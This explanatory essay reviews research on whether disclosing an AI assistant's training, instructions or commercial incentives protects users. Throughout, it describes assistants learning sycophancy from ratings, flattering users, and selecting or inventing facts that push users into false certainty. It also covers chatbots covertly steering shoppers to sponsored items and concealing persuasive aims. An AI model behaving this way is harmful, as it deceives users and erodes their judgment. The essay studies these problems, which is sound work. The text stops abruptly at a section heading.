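# Does telling users what an assistant is optimized for protect them from persuasion?

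## What an assistant is optimized for, and ways of telling users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in conversation. Companies build them on large language models, which generate text, and train and instruct those models to pursue particular goals. An assistant's optimization target is whatever its training, its instructions or the business behind it push it to achieve, such as user approval, time spent in conversation, sales or a change in the user's opinion. This target may differ from what the user wants, and one proposed protection is to tell the user what it is.

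Suppose a user who has quarrelled with her sister asks a chatbot whether she was right. The chatbot's developer trained it partly on users' ratings of earlier answers. An answer that takes her side will probably please her more than one that asks how her sister saw things. If earlier users rated pleasing answers highly, training has made the chatbot more likely to take her side, whatever happened in the quarrel, but she sees only a fluent, sympathetic answer.

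In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This was the company's early assessment of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but researchers have since worked out in detail the mechanism it describes.

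### Three sources of an optimization target

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score is often based on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and uses it to score new answers without human raters.

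Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this process (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a score r such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β stands for how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, and, for simplicity, all agreeing answers earn one score and all corrections another. Training changes the odds of agreement from 1:1 to 1.5^β:1. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β = 5, it agrees 88% of the time, well above that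 preference. The result also depends on the starting model. One that agreed with the error only 1% of the time would reach about 7% with β = 5.

Real reward models do not always score agreement above correction. Shapira and his co-authors used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

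The human preference for agreeable answers also looks weaker than the usual account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user was right. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the category closest to the quarrel, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes by ordinary users and slightly negative in one that drew annotators from five countries. Optimizing hard for a weak average preference can still do damage, but only on the kinds of prompt where that preference exists.

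Factors other than ratings can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge and found about 3 points more inappropriate agreement when the judge's grading rules stressed values such as supportiveness than when they suppressed them. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question, without any training, added about 7 points on average across 14 models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar effect from training for a friendly tone.

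The deployer's instructions also shape how an assistant behaves, separately from its training. A deployer is whoever puts a model into a product, which may not be the company that trained it. The deployer writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally never sees. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, produced a flattering chatbot just by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, instructed five models to steer shoppers towards books that the researchers had picked at random as "sponsored". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, instructed a chatbot to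 argue for government policies without revealing that it was trying to persuade. None of these studies retrained a model. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the model separately in its 2025 repair, updating the system prompt on the Sunday night and starting to replace the model on the Monday.

A company's business model may also influence what its assistant is optimized for. Subscriptions bring in money for as long as the user stays, and advertising or commission does so when the user looks or buys. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose objectives the deploying organization sets. Their proposal is an argument, not a measured result, and a company that would profit from a behaviour has not necessarily trained for it. Still, commercial incentives can affect the model through the staff who choose the training signals,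 write the instructions and pick the version to release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the April 2025 model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, argue that developers have little commercial reason to remove flattery, since participants in their experiments trusted and preferred the flattering chatbot even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict.

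A true statement about one of these sources can leave users unaware of the other two. A bookshop could truthfully say that the developer trained its model to be accurate, while using the system prompt to make the model push certain titles. A subscription service could truthfully say that no advertiser pays it, while its model has learned from ratings to side with users. Even a true statement of intentions can mislead users about behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should act, discouraged sycophancy the whole time GPT-4o was flattering people.

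### Five kinds of disclosure

Suppose the quarrel chatbot belongs to a relationship-advice app. The developer trained the model partly on ratings, the app's system prompt includes an instruction to recommend paid counselling, and the app's owner earns a monthly fee and a commission. The owner could truthfully tell users several different things.

| Kind of disclosure | Sample sentence | What the user still does not learn |
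|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." | Anything about its goals |
| General warning | "Companies can build AI chatbots that try to change your mind." | Whether this one does |
| Intent disclosure | "We have instructed this chatbot to persuade you to book a counsellor, by stressing how much the quarrel has hurt you." | Who earns money from the booking |
| Tendency warning | "This chatbot often takes your side, even when you are wrong." | Why it does so |
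| Incentive disclosure | "We earn a commission on every counselling session you book here." | Whether the commission affects the advice |

European law has required the identity disclosure since August 2026. The other four differ in how much the user has to work out for herself. After an intent disclosure, she knows what to look out for in the conversation. After an incentive disclosure, she has to guess how the commission might bias the advice, and she may overestimate or underestimate its effect. A tendency warning describes a habit of the assistant, so it helps only if she can recognize that habit when it is directed at her.

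Actual notices often combine several kinds of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants a card that described the policy the chatbot would argue for, its method, and the instruction it had been given to conceal its aim. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole card, not of each part separately.

### Persuasion, sycophancy and reliance

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false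 belief.

The same authors concede that real conversations mix these. A chatbot that argues from accurate facts but hides its aim offers reasons while withholding something the listener would want to know when weighing them. A disclosure notice that halves a chatbot's persuasive effect has protected the user if the arguments were bad or one-sided, but if they were good, she may have lost something by discounting them.

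Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. The difficulty is in judging what is warranted. Telling a user that she was right is not sycophantic if she was right. A chatbot can also flatter a user while contradicting her. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that she thinks she did something wrong and is told that she did what was right for her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured sycophancy as agreement with false facts, approval of conduct in personal conflicts, support for political views the user already holds, and failure to question how the user frames a situation. A warning that works against one of these forms may not work against another.

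*Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers both over-reliance, which means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting advice when it is correct. A warning that only makes people distrust everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Ideally, people would show discernment, accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

Studies also need to measure perception and influence separately. Perception is how users rate an assistant, such as how objective or trustworthy they find it. Influence is how much it changes what they believe or do. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot, then asked whether they had been in the right in their own conflict and whether they ought to apologize. Someone can rate the chatbot poorly and still become more convinced that she was right. Ratings can also miss flattery altogether. *Sycophantic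 AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the *Science* study, reports that participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did a chatbot instructed to find fault with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises a similar worry about judging assistants by user approval alone.

### How to read the trials

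The best evidence on disclosure comes from randomized trials. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no notice, an AI label, or the label plus the chatbot's instructions. Everyone then talked to an identical chatbot, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the notice.

In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted such books without disclosing it. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label disclosed the promotion, 55.5% did so, a fall of 5.7 percentage points, or about 9% of the original rate. The difference was not statistically significant, which means that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance even if disclosure had no effect.

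The notice in the shopping experiment may still have had an effect. The experiment's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, before any correction for multiple comparisons. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The data are therefore consistent with either a useless notice or a fairly useful one.

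Other trials use rating scales, which differ from study to study. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's d. Disclosing the political chatbot's instructions reduced its effect on opinions by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, a d of 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 places the average member of the higher-scoring group at about the 60th percentile of the other. A shift that small in each person can still matter across millions of conversations.

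To show that a notice has little or no effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They state in advance the smallest effect they would care about, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their bounds at ±3.7 points. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. It lies inside the bounds, so any effect of the label on persuasion in that setting was small.

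Ibrahim and colleagues counted a d of 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. Their banner warning that the chatbot may agree with users who are wrong changed participants' belief that they were right by −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.03. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not significant. It also extends beyond −0.15, so a benefit large enough to matter remains possible, and the title of their paper is firmer than this result allows. For willingness to repair the conflict, where an increase would be a benefit, a longer banner that also mentioned harms gave an interval from −0.12 to 0.09, which rules out an increase of 0.15.

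Participants in these three trials were not told what the model's training had rewarded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed an instruction, Salvi and his co-authors a sponsor, and Ibrahim and her co-authors a tendency that they had produced with a system prompt. Researchers in most other trials also disclosed one of these. They have seldom tested a statement of the training objective, such as "We trained this chatbot to give answers that users rate highly." Users would have to work out from that statement how the chatbot behaves, and some might well take it as a recommendation.

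## What a fully informed, rational user could still be led to believe

The simplest way to use a disclosure is to subtract the bias. Suppose the relationship app's chatbot rates how much counselling would help the user, from 0 to 100, and she knows that it always adds 20 points because its owner earns a commission. She can then read a rating of 80 as 60, and the commission does her no harm. But a notice such as "We earn a commission on every session" gives only the direction of the bias. If the chatbot might add anything from 0 to 40 points, she can subtract the average, 20, and still be wrong by up to 20 points either way.

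She should also give the rating less weight. Write the message as m = s + b, where s is the true value and b is the bias. If both follow bell curves, with averages s₀ and b₀ and variances V(s) and V(b), her best estimate of the true value is

s₀ + [V(s) / (V(s) + V(b))] × (m − b₀ − s₀).

If she knows the bias exactly, V(b) is zero, the fraction is 1, and she subtracts the bias. If she is as unsure of the bias as of the truth, the fraction is 1/2, and she moves half as far from her starting estimate. She would discount an accurate chatbot just as heavily if it carried the same vague notice. *Truth and Deception* (2026) reaches a similar result for senders who choose how much to distort. There, the listener's uncertainty about what the sender gains adds noise to the message.

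Subtraction works only if the adviser does not react to it. An adviser who expects the listener to take off 20 points can add 40. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that an adviser who always wants the same outcome and can say anything without penalty cannot persuade a rational listener. He would send any message that worked, true or not, so she would learn nothing from it. Persuading her requires some constraint on what he says, such as facts she can check, a reputation he could lose or a strategy he cannot abandon.

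The economists Chung and Harbaugh studied a game that models situations such as a salesperson recommending one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. If the customer knows that one product earns the salesperson a higher commission, she partly discounts a recommendation for it and more often buys nothing. If she is unsure whether the salesperson is biased, Chung and Harbaugh predict that biased salespeople lie more, while unbiased ones recommend the product a biased one wouldn't, to avoid looking biased. Disclosing the commission can reduce these distortions, but the advice may still be biased.

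Disclosure can also make matters worse even when everyone reasons well. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares advisers who must reveal their bias with advisers who need not. In many of its cases, both the adviser and the listener did better without disclosure, because hiding the bias let the more biased adviser communicate more precisely. Disclosing a bias also changes how a listener interprets silence. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), an expert may say nothing because he knows nothing or because he is hiding news, and his bias determines whether he would hide good news or bad. If the listener knows he is biased upwards, she suspects that his silence means bad news.

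### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far a sender can influence a rational listener who knows the sender's whole strategy. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge will convict if his estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the results in full.

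Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 reports are wrong, so each one leaves her with a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5. At that point she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

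The judge's knowledge of how the investigation works does limit the prosecutor. If she mistook it for a perfect test, he could choose one that always came out "guilty", and she would convict all 100 defendants. She also gets no fewer verdicts right by following his reports. If she ignored them and acquitted everyone, she would get 70 right. By following them she also gets 70 right, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. The prosecutor therefore gains 60 convictions without making her verdicts any more accurate.

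The judge's average belief does not change either. She ends at 0.5 in 60 cases and at 0 in the other 40, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. As Little proves, if a rational listener understands the sender's strategy, her average belief across all the messages she might receive equals her belief before hearing one. The prosecutor gets more convictions by making the judge's belief just reach the threshold as often as possible. A shop could do the same with customers who buy once they are just confident enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in practice, those targets are probably not fully rational.

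The result assumes that the prosecutor cannot depart from his announced strategy. Little is skeptical that this assumption fits most political campaigning, partisan media or lobbying. It may fit a chatbot somewhat better, because the developer and deployer settle its training and system prompt before the user arrives. But she normally doesn't see the training or the prompt, and they can change both without telling her. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who cannot commit to a strategy never gains more than one who can, so 60 convictions is the most that any prosecutor could get from this judge.

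### A user who knows that her chatbot may flatter her

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants one particular verdict, a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user thinks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation with such a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, the true answer is always the same (for example, that vaccines are safe), and the user initially gives it a 50% probability.

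In each round, the user first states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two facts, such as news stories, each of which supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and may invent a fact to do so. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. Finally, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

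Chandra and his co-authors simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They classed a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. For comparison, they cite an estimate that current models are sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always reports a random true fact. A fact against vaccines has probability 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5, and each fact in their favour divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, 12 more messages against vaccines than for them bring her to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% certainty. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of conversations with a chatbot that always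 flatters, since the facts no longer matter and she is equally likely to end up certain of either answer. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 produced this outcome significantly more often than impartiality did.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters but reports only true facts has two facts to choose from, and it can support her unless both contradict her, so it does so 64% of the time. If she is less than about 71% confident of the falsehood, its messages still push her towards the truth on average. Above that point, she states the false opinion so often that the selected facts push her further from the truth. If she starts at 50%, receiving three more messages that support the falsehood than contradict it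 raises her confidence in it to 77%. In the simulations, this truthful sycophant caused fewer spirals than the one that invents facts, but significantly more than an impartial chatbot, again even at a rate of 0.1.

The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation. A perfect reasoner would do the same if warned that a chatbot tends to be sycophantic but not told how often. She spiralled much less often than the naive user at every rate above zero. With the inventing chatbot, spirals were still significantly more common than the impartial baseline at rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They became rarer from 0.6 upwards, where the chatbot's constant agreement revealed its sycophancy.

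Chandra and colleagues found that the truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than the inventing one did, with significant increases at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above. They suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention, and their model's results support this. At full sycophancy, the inventing chatbot always agrees with the user. The truthful one agrees 64% of the time when she is wrong and 84% of the time when she is right, compared with 40% and 60% for an impartial chatbot.

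Bayes' rule also limits how often the informed user can spiral. If she understands the chatbot correctly, then whenever she first becomes 99% sure of something, she is right at least 99% of the time. Since she started at even odds, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The figure may be higher at a particular rate. The limit would also apply at the chatbot's true rate if the warning had stated it. The naive user, by comparison, spiralled in half of her conversations with a chatbot that always flattered.

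When the inventing chatbot is highly sycophantic, the informed user works out that it is unreliable and ignores most of what it reports. She avoids a false belief, but she doesn't learn whether vaccines are safe, and her estimate stays near 50%.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user trying to discover a pattern tells the chatbot her current hypothesis, h*, and it gives her an example. An unbiased chatbot draws examples from the real process, and with enough of them she comes to favour whichever hypothesis fits that process best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples she would expect to see if h* were true.

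Suppose she takes these for ordinary evidence. Let d₀ be what she had seen before and d₁ the new example. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might receive,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, a user is as confident in any hypothesis as she was before she asked. Individual users' confidence does change, because each keeps receiving examples that fit whatever she proposed. If 100 users each begin 70% confident of a wrong rule and 30% confident of the right one, a long conversation will leave about 70 of them almost certain of the wrong rule and about 30 almost certain of the right one. The group's average confidence in the right rule is still about 30%.

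The proof assumes that the user does not know how the chatbot picks its examples. If she knew, she would realize it would have produced the same kind of example whether or not her hypothesis was true, and she would not change her belief. An accurate disclosure would therefore prevent the false confidence, but she would need examples from another source to find the rule.

Batista and Griffiths tested the naive version on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences, and they stated their best guess and their confidence in it. Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those whose chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to show. Confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100 in the random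 group and rose by 5.4 in the group with the uninstructed chatbot.

The chatbot without such instructions gave much the same results as one told to confirm each guess, as the model would predict if the uninstructed chatbot confirmed guesses by default. In one planned comparison, 14.1% of participants found the rule with a chatbot told to contradict guesses, against 8.4% with the confirming one, but the difference was not significant. The researchers did not tell any group how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment leaves open whether a warning would have helped.

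### Other sources, leaving, and real users

The user in Chandra's model hears only from the chatbot. Suppose she also receives impartial facts from elsewhere, each 60% likely to support the truth. If a step means multiplying or dividing her odds by 1.5, each outside fact moves a naive user one-fifth of a step towards the truth on average. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, a chatbot that always flatters and can invent facts moves her almost a full step the other way each round. She would need more than five outside facts per chatbot reply to start recovering. If the chatbot can report only true facts, it moves her 0.28 of a step towards the falsehood each round, and two outside facts per reply are enough.

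The informed user needs much less help because she discounts the chatbot's replies and gives outside facts full weight. Any steady supply of such facts will eventually lead her to the truth.

Other evidence also helps the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that after a "guilty" report, even a little more information would improve her decisions. Suppose she will also hear an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. If the prosecutor knows this, his best investigation reports "guilty" for the 30 guilty defendants and only 20 innocent ones, so that she convicts even when the witness disagrees. Convictions fall from 60 to 50, and correct verdicts rise from 70 to 80. However, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that when revealing evidence is costly for an adviser, he has more reason to conceal it if the listener will get information elsewhere.

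Leaving early also limits the damage. In Chandra's model, a naive user who always stopped after 11 replies could never become 99% confident of a falsehood, because that takes at least 12. With a chatbot that always flatters, about 9% of naive users would reach that confidence in exactly 12. Users in the simulations cannot leave, and real users may stay longest with the chatbots that agree with them, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering one.

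A user could also ask her question without stating an opinion. Chandra and his co-authors simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, and it caused significantly fewer spirals among naive users than the sycophantic one. But a chatbot may be able to guess her opinion from a stored profile or an earlier conversation.

The models also assume that the chatbot and the user influence each other, and real conversations give some support for this. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which users expressed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which chatbot and user influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the feedback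 loop in conversations that already involved delusions, but it doesn't show how common such conversations are.

Chandra and his co-authors describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also infers that real people should fare worse, although it warns that they may behave very differently from the model. The inference holds only for someone with the same information as the ideal user. For example, a person who can call her doctor may do better than a perfect reasoner who can only talk to a chatbot.

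Real people given the same information may well do worse than the ideal user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies, applies Bayes' rule without error and takes no pleasure in praise. In experiments on human advisers, people who learned of a conflict of interest often discounted the advice too little, and trials of sycophancy warnings suggest that people can notice flattery and still be influenced by it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during long conversations that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

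*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) offers one possible explanation. Its model includes how strongly the chatbot agrees with the user and how much she enjoys being flattered. When the combined effect is weak, she reasons like the ideal user even if the chatbot flatters her, but when it is strong enough, a false belief can sustain itself. A user who has been warned knows about the chatbot's agreement, but she may enjoy it almost as much as before.

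## Experiments on warning people about persuasive speech and advertising

The ideal user in Chandra's model hears a warning once and then weighs every message correctly. Psychologists have studied how real people respond to warnings since the early 1960s, first with speeches and written arguments and later with advertising. Their experiments tested factors that also vary with chatbot notices, such as what the warning mentions, when people see it and how much they care about the topic, though they did not involve AI assistants.

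### Three ways a warning could work

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use what they know about persuasion to cope with it. In the model, an agent, such as a salesperson, tries to influence a target, who draws on knowledge of the topic, the agent and persuasion itself. The user who quarrelled with her sister, for example, knows something about counselling (the topic) and the company behind her app (the agent). Her persuasion knowledge consists of her beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how effective and fair those tactics are, and how she can respond.

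Suppose the chatbot writes that the quarrel must have hurt her deeply, and she takes this as sympathy. If she then learns that the chatbot has instructions to stress her hurt in order to sell counselling, she sees the same sentence as a sales tactic. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. An intent disclosure that describes the method could cause this change directly, whereas after a notice about the owner's commission she would have to connect the commission with the sympathy herself.

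A user who recognizes a persuasive tactic won't necessarily resist it. She may conclude that the chatbot is trying to sell her something and also that counselling would help.

Two other theories predict resistance more directly. One is that a warned person counterargues, meaning she thinks of objections to the message and reasons for her own view. This takes time, attention and some idea of the arguments to come. The other is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. It is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels someone is threatening, in this case the freedom to hold an opinion. Someone who hears that a speaker wants to change her mind may resist without thinking of any objections.

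If warnings work by prompting people to think of counterarguments, a company should tell users what the chatbot will argue and give them time to think about it. If warnings work through reactance, which is resistance to feeling pressured, telling users that the chatbot is meant to persuade them would be enough, but they might reject its good arguments along with its bad ones.

### Warnings of topic and warnings of intent

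In two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977, students were told the topic and position of a message that argued against their own view, and wrote down their thoughts for a few minutes before receiving it. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) compares these students with others who had received neither the warning nor the message. The warned students agreed less with the message's position, with a d of −0.74 in the first experiment (120 people in the comparison) and −0.75 in the second (45 people), so the message had moved them away from the view it argued for. However, asking people to write down their thoughts also encourages them to think of objections, so the warning may not account for the whole effect.

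Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, told some students, but not others, that a message about university policy was meant to persuade them. The policy affected some students directly and others only indirectly. The warning reduced agreement and favourable thoughts and increased counterarguments, especially among students affected directly. Wood and Quinn calculated an effect on agreement of d = −1.32 for the 41 students affected directly and d = −0.17 for the other 75, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.28 for the latter group.

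Petty and Cacioppo had predicted this pattern from reactance theory, which implies that people mind a threat to their freedom more when the topic matters to them. But the result could also arise because people think harder about topics that matter to them, which would fit with the warned students producing more counterarguments.

An earlier experiment by Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, compared the two kinds of warning. They warned some people ten minutes before a speech and others just before it began. Warning people that the speaker intended to persuade them reduced persuasion in both cases. Warning them of the speaker's topic and position reduced it only with the ten-minute delay, as one would expect if people needed time to prepare objections. Hass and Grady suggested that the two warnings may work through different mechanisms.

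A chatbot's intent disclosure usually contains both a warning of persuasive intent and a warning of topic and position. If Hass and Grady are right, the warning of intent could work immediately, but the warning of topic and position would help users less if they start typing straight away.

### Two meta-analyses of forewarning

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones. They looked for experiments in which researchers warned people, no more than 15 minutes ahead, of an appeal against their existing opinion. They left out trials of inoculation, which adds arguments and their refutations to the warning. Researchers measured opinions between the warning and the appeal in 25 experiments and after the appeal in 23, and two experiments did both. The main estimates use 20 of the first group and 17 of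 the second, because the rest added something else, such as a distracting task.

In the table, a positive d means that warned people agreed with the appeal more than unwarned people did.

| When researchers measured opinions | Experiments | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal, main estimate | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Before the appeal, involving topic | 3 | −0.31 | −0.61 to −0.02 |
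| Before the appeal, less involving topic | 3 | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.27 |
| After the appeal, main estimate | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| After the appeal, involving topic | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
| After the appeal, less involving topic | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| After the appeal, with a distracting task following the warning | 3 | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 |

The main estimate after the appeal, −0.38, places the average warned person at about the 35th percentile of agreement among people who heard the same appeal without a warning. The warning reduced the appeal's effect but did not eliminate it. In seven experiments that included a group with neither warning nor appeal, people who received both still ended up closer to the appeal's position than that group did (d = 0.21). This estimate is less secure than the others because its interval excludes zero under one statistical method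 (0.06 to 0.37) but not under another that allows for real differences between experiments (−0.15 to 0.61).

The rows for involving and less involving topics come from experiments that compared the two directly, for example by telling students that a new exam requirement would start either soon or years later. After the appeal, warnings produced strong resistance when the topic affected people soon and none on average when it did not. The effect on involving topics ranged from −0.17 to −2.70 across experiments, and in one experiment resistance was greater on the less involving topic. Seven other experiments used only less involving topics, and in those, warnings produced some resistance (−0.23). A personal stake therefore probably makes a warning work better, but how much better is uncertain.

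Before the appeal, warned people on average moved towards the position they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn argue that people dislike seeming gullible, and that someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid the embarrassment by agreeing in advance. In line with this, the shift was large when people expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). However, experimenters who used experts also tended to describe the appeal as highly persuasive, so expertise alone may not explain the difference. The shift almost disappeared when experimenters told people that the appeal was cancelled (0.08). The shift also doesn't seem to have made the appeal more persuasive. In one experiment that measured opinions before and after the appeal, d fell from 0.24 to zero.

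A notice that describes a chatbot as extremely persuasive might therefore move some users towards the chatbot's position before the conversation starts. The shift would probably be temporary, but it could mislead researchers who ask for users' opinions between the notice and the conversation.

The meta-analyses favour counterarguing over reactance as the explanation for resistance. A distracting task between the warning and the appeal removed the resistance, although distraction should not stop people from resenting a threat to their freedom. Resistance was also about equally strong whether the warning mentioned only the intent to persuade (−0.45), only the topic and position (−0.42) or all of these (−0.39), whereas reactance theory predicts that mentioning intent matters most. Wood and Quinn caution that few experimenters measured what people felt after a warning, so reactance may still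 play a part. In three experiments that varied the delay between warning and appeal, all on topics that mattered to the participants, people resisted more when they had a few minutes to think.

Wood and Quinn suggest that a good warning would reach people while they are focused on the topic and able to think about it, and might also urge them to think carefully. Most AI notices do not do this. A line of small print under the text box gives a user little reason to prepare objections.

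In these experiments, resistance means keeping one's original opinion, right or wrong. Warnings led people to find reasons for what they already believed, so a warned user who is mistaken about a medicine might resist a chatbot's accurate correction. The experiments also used appeals that people disagreed with, whereas a flattering chatbot mostly takes the user's side, which leaves her little to argue against. In four experiments that instead warned people of an appeal supporting their own side, the warning had no significant effect on opinions before the appeal (−0.10, interval −0.45 to 0.26).

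### Sponsorship labels

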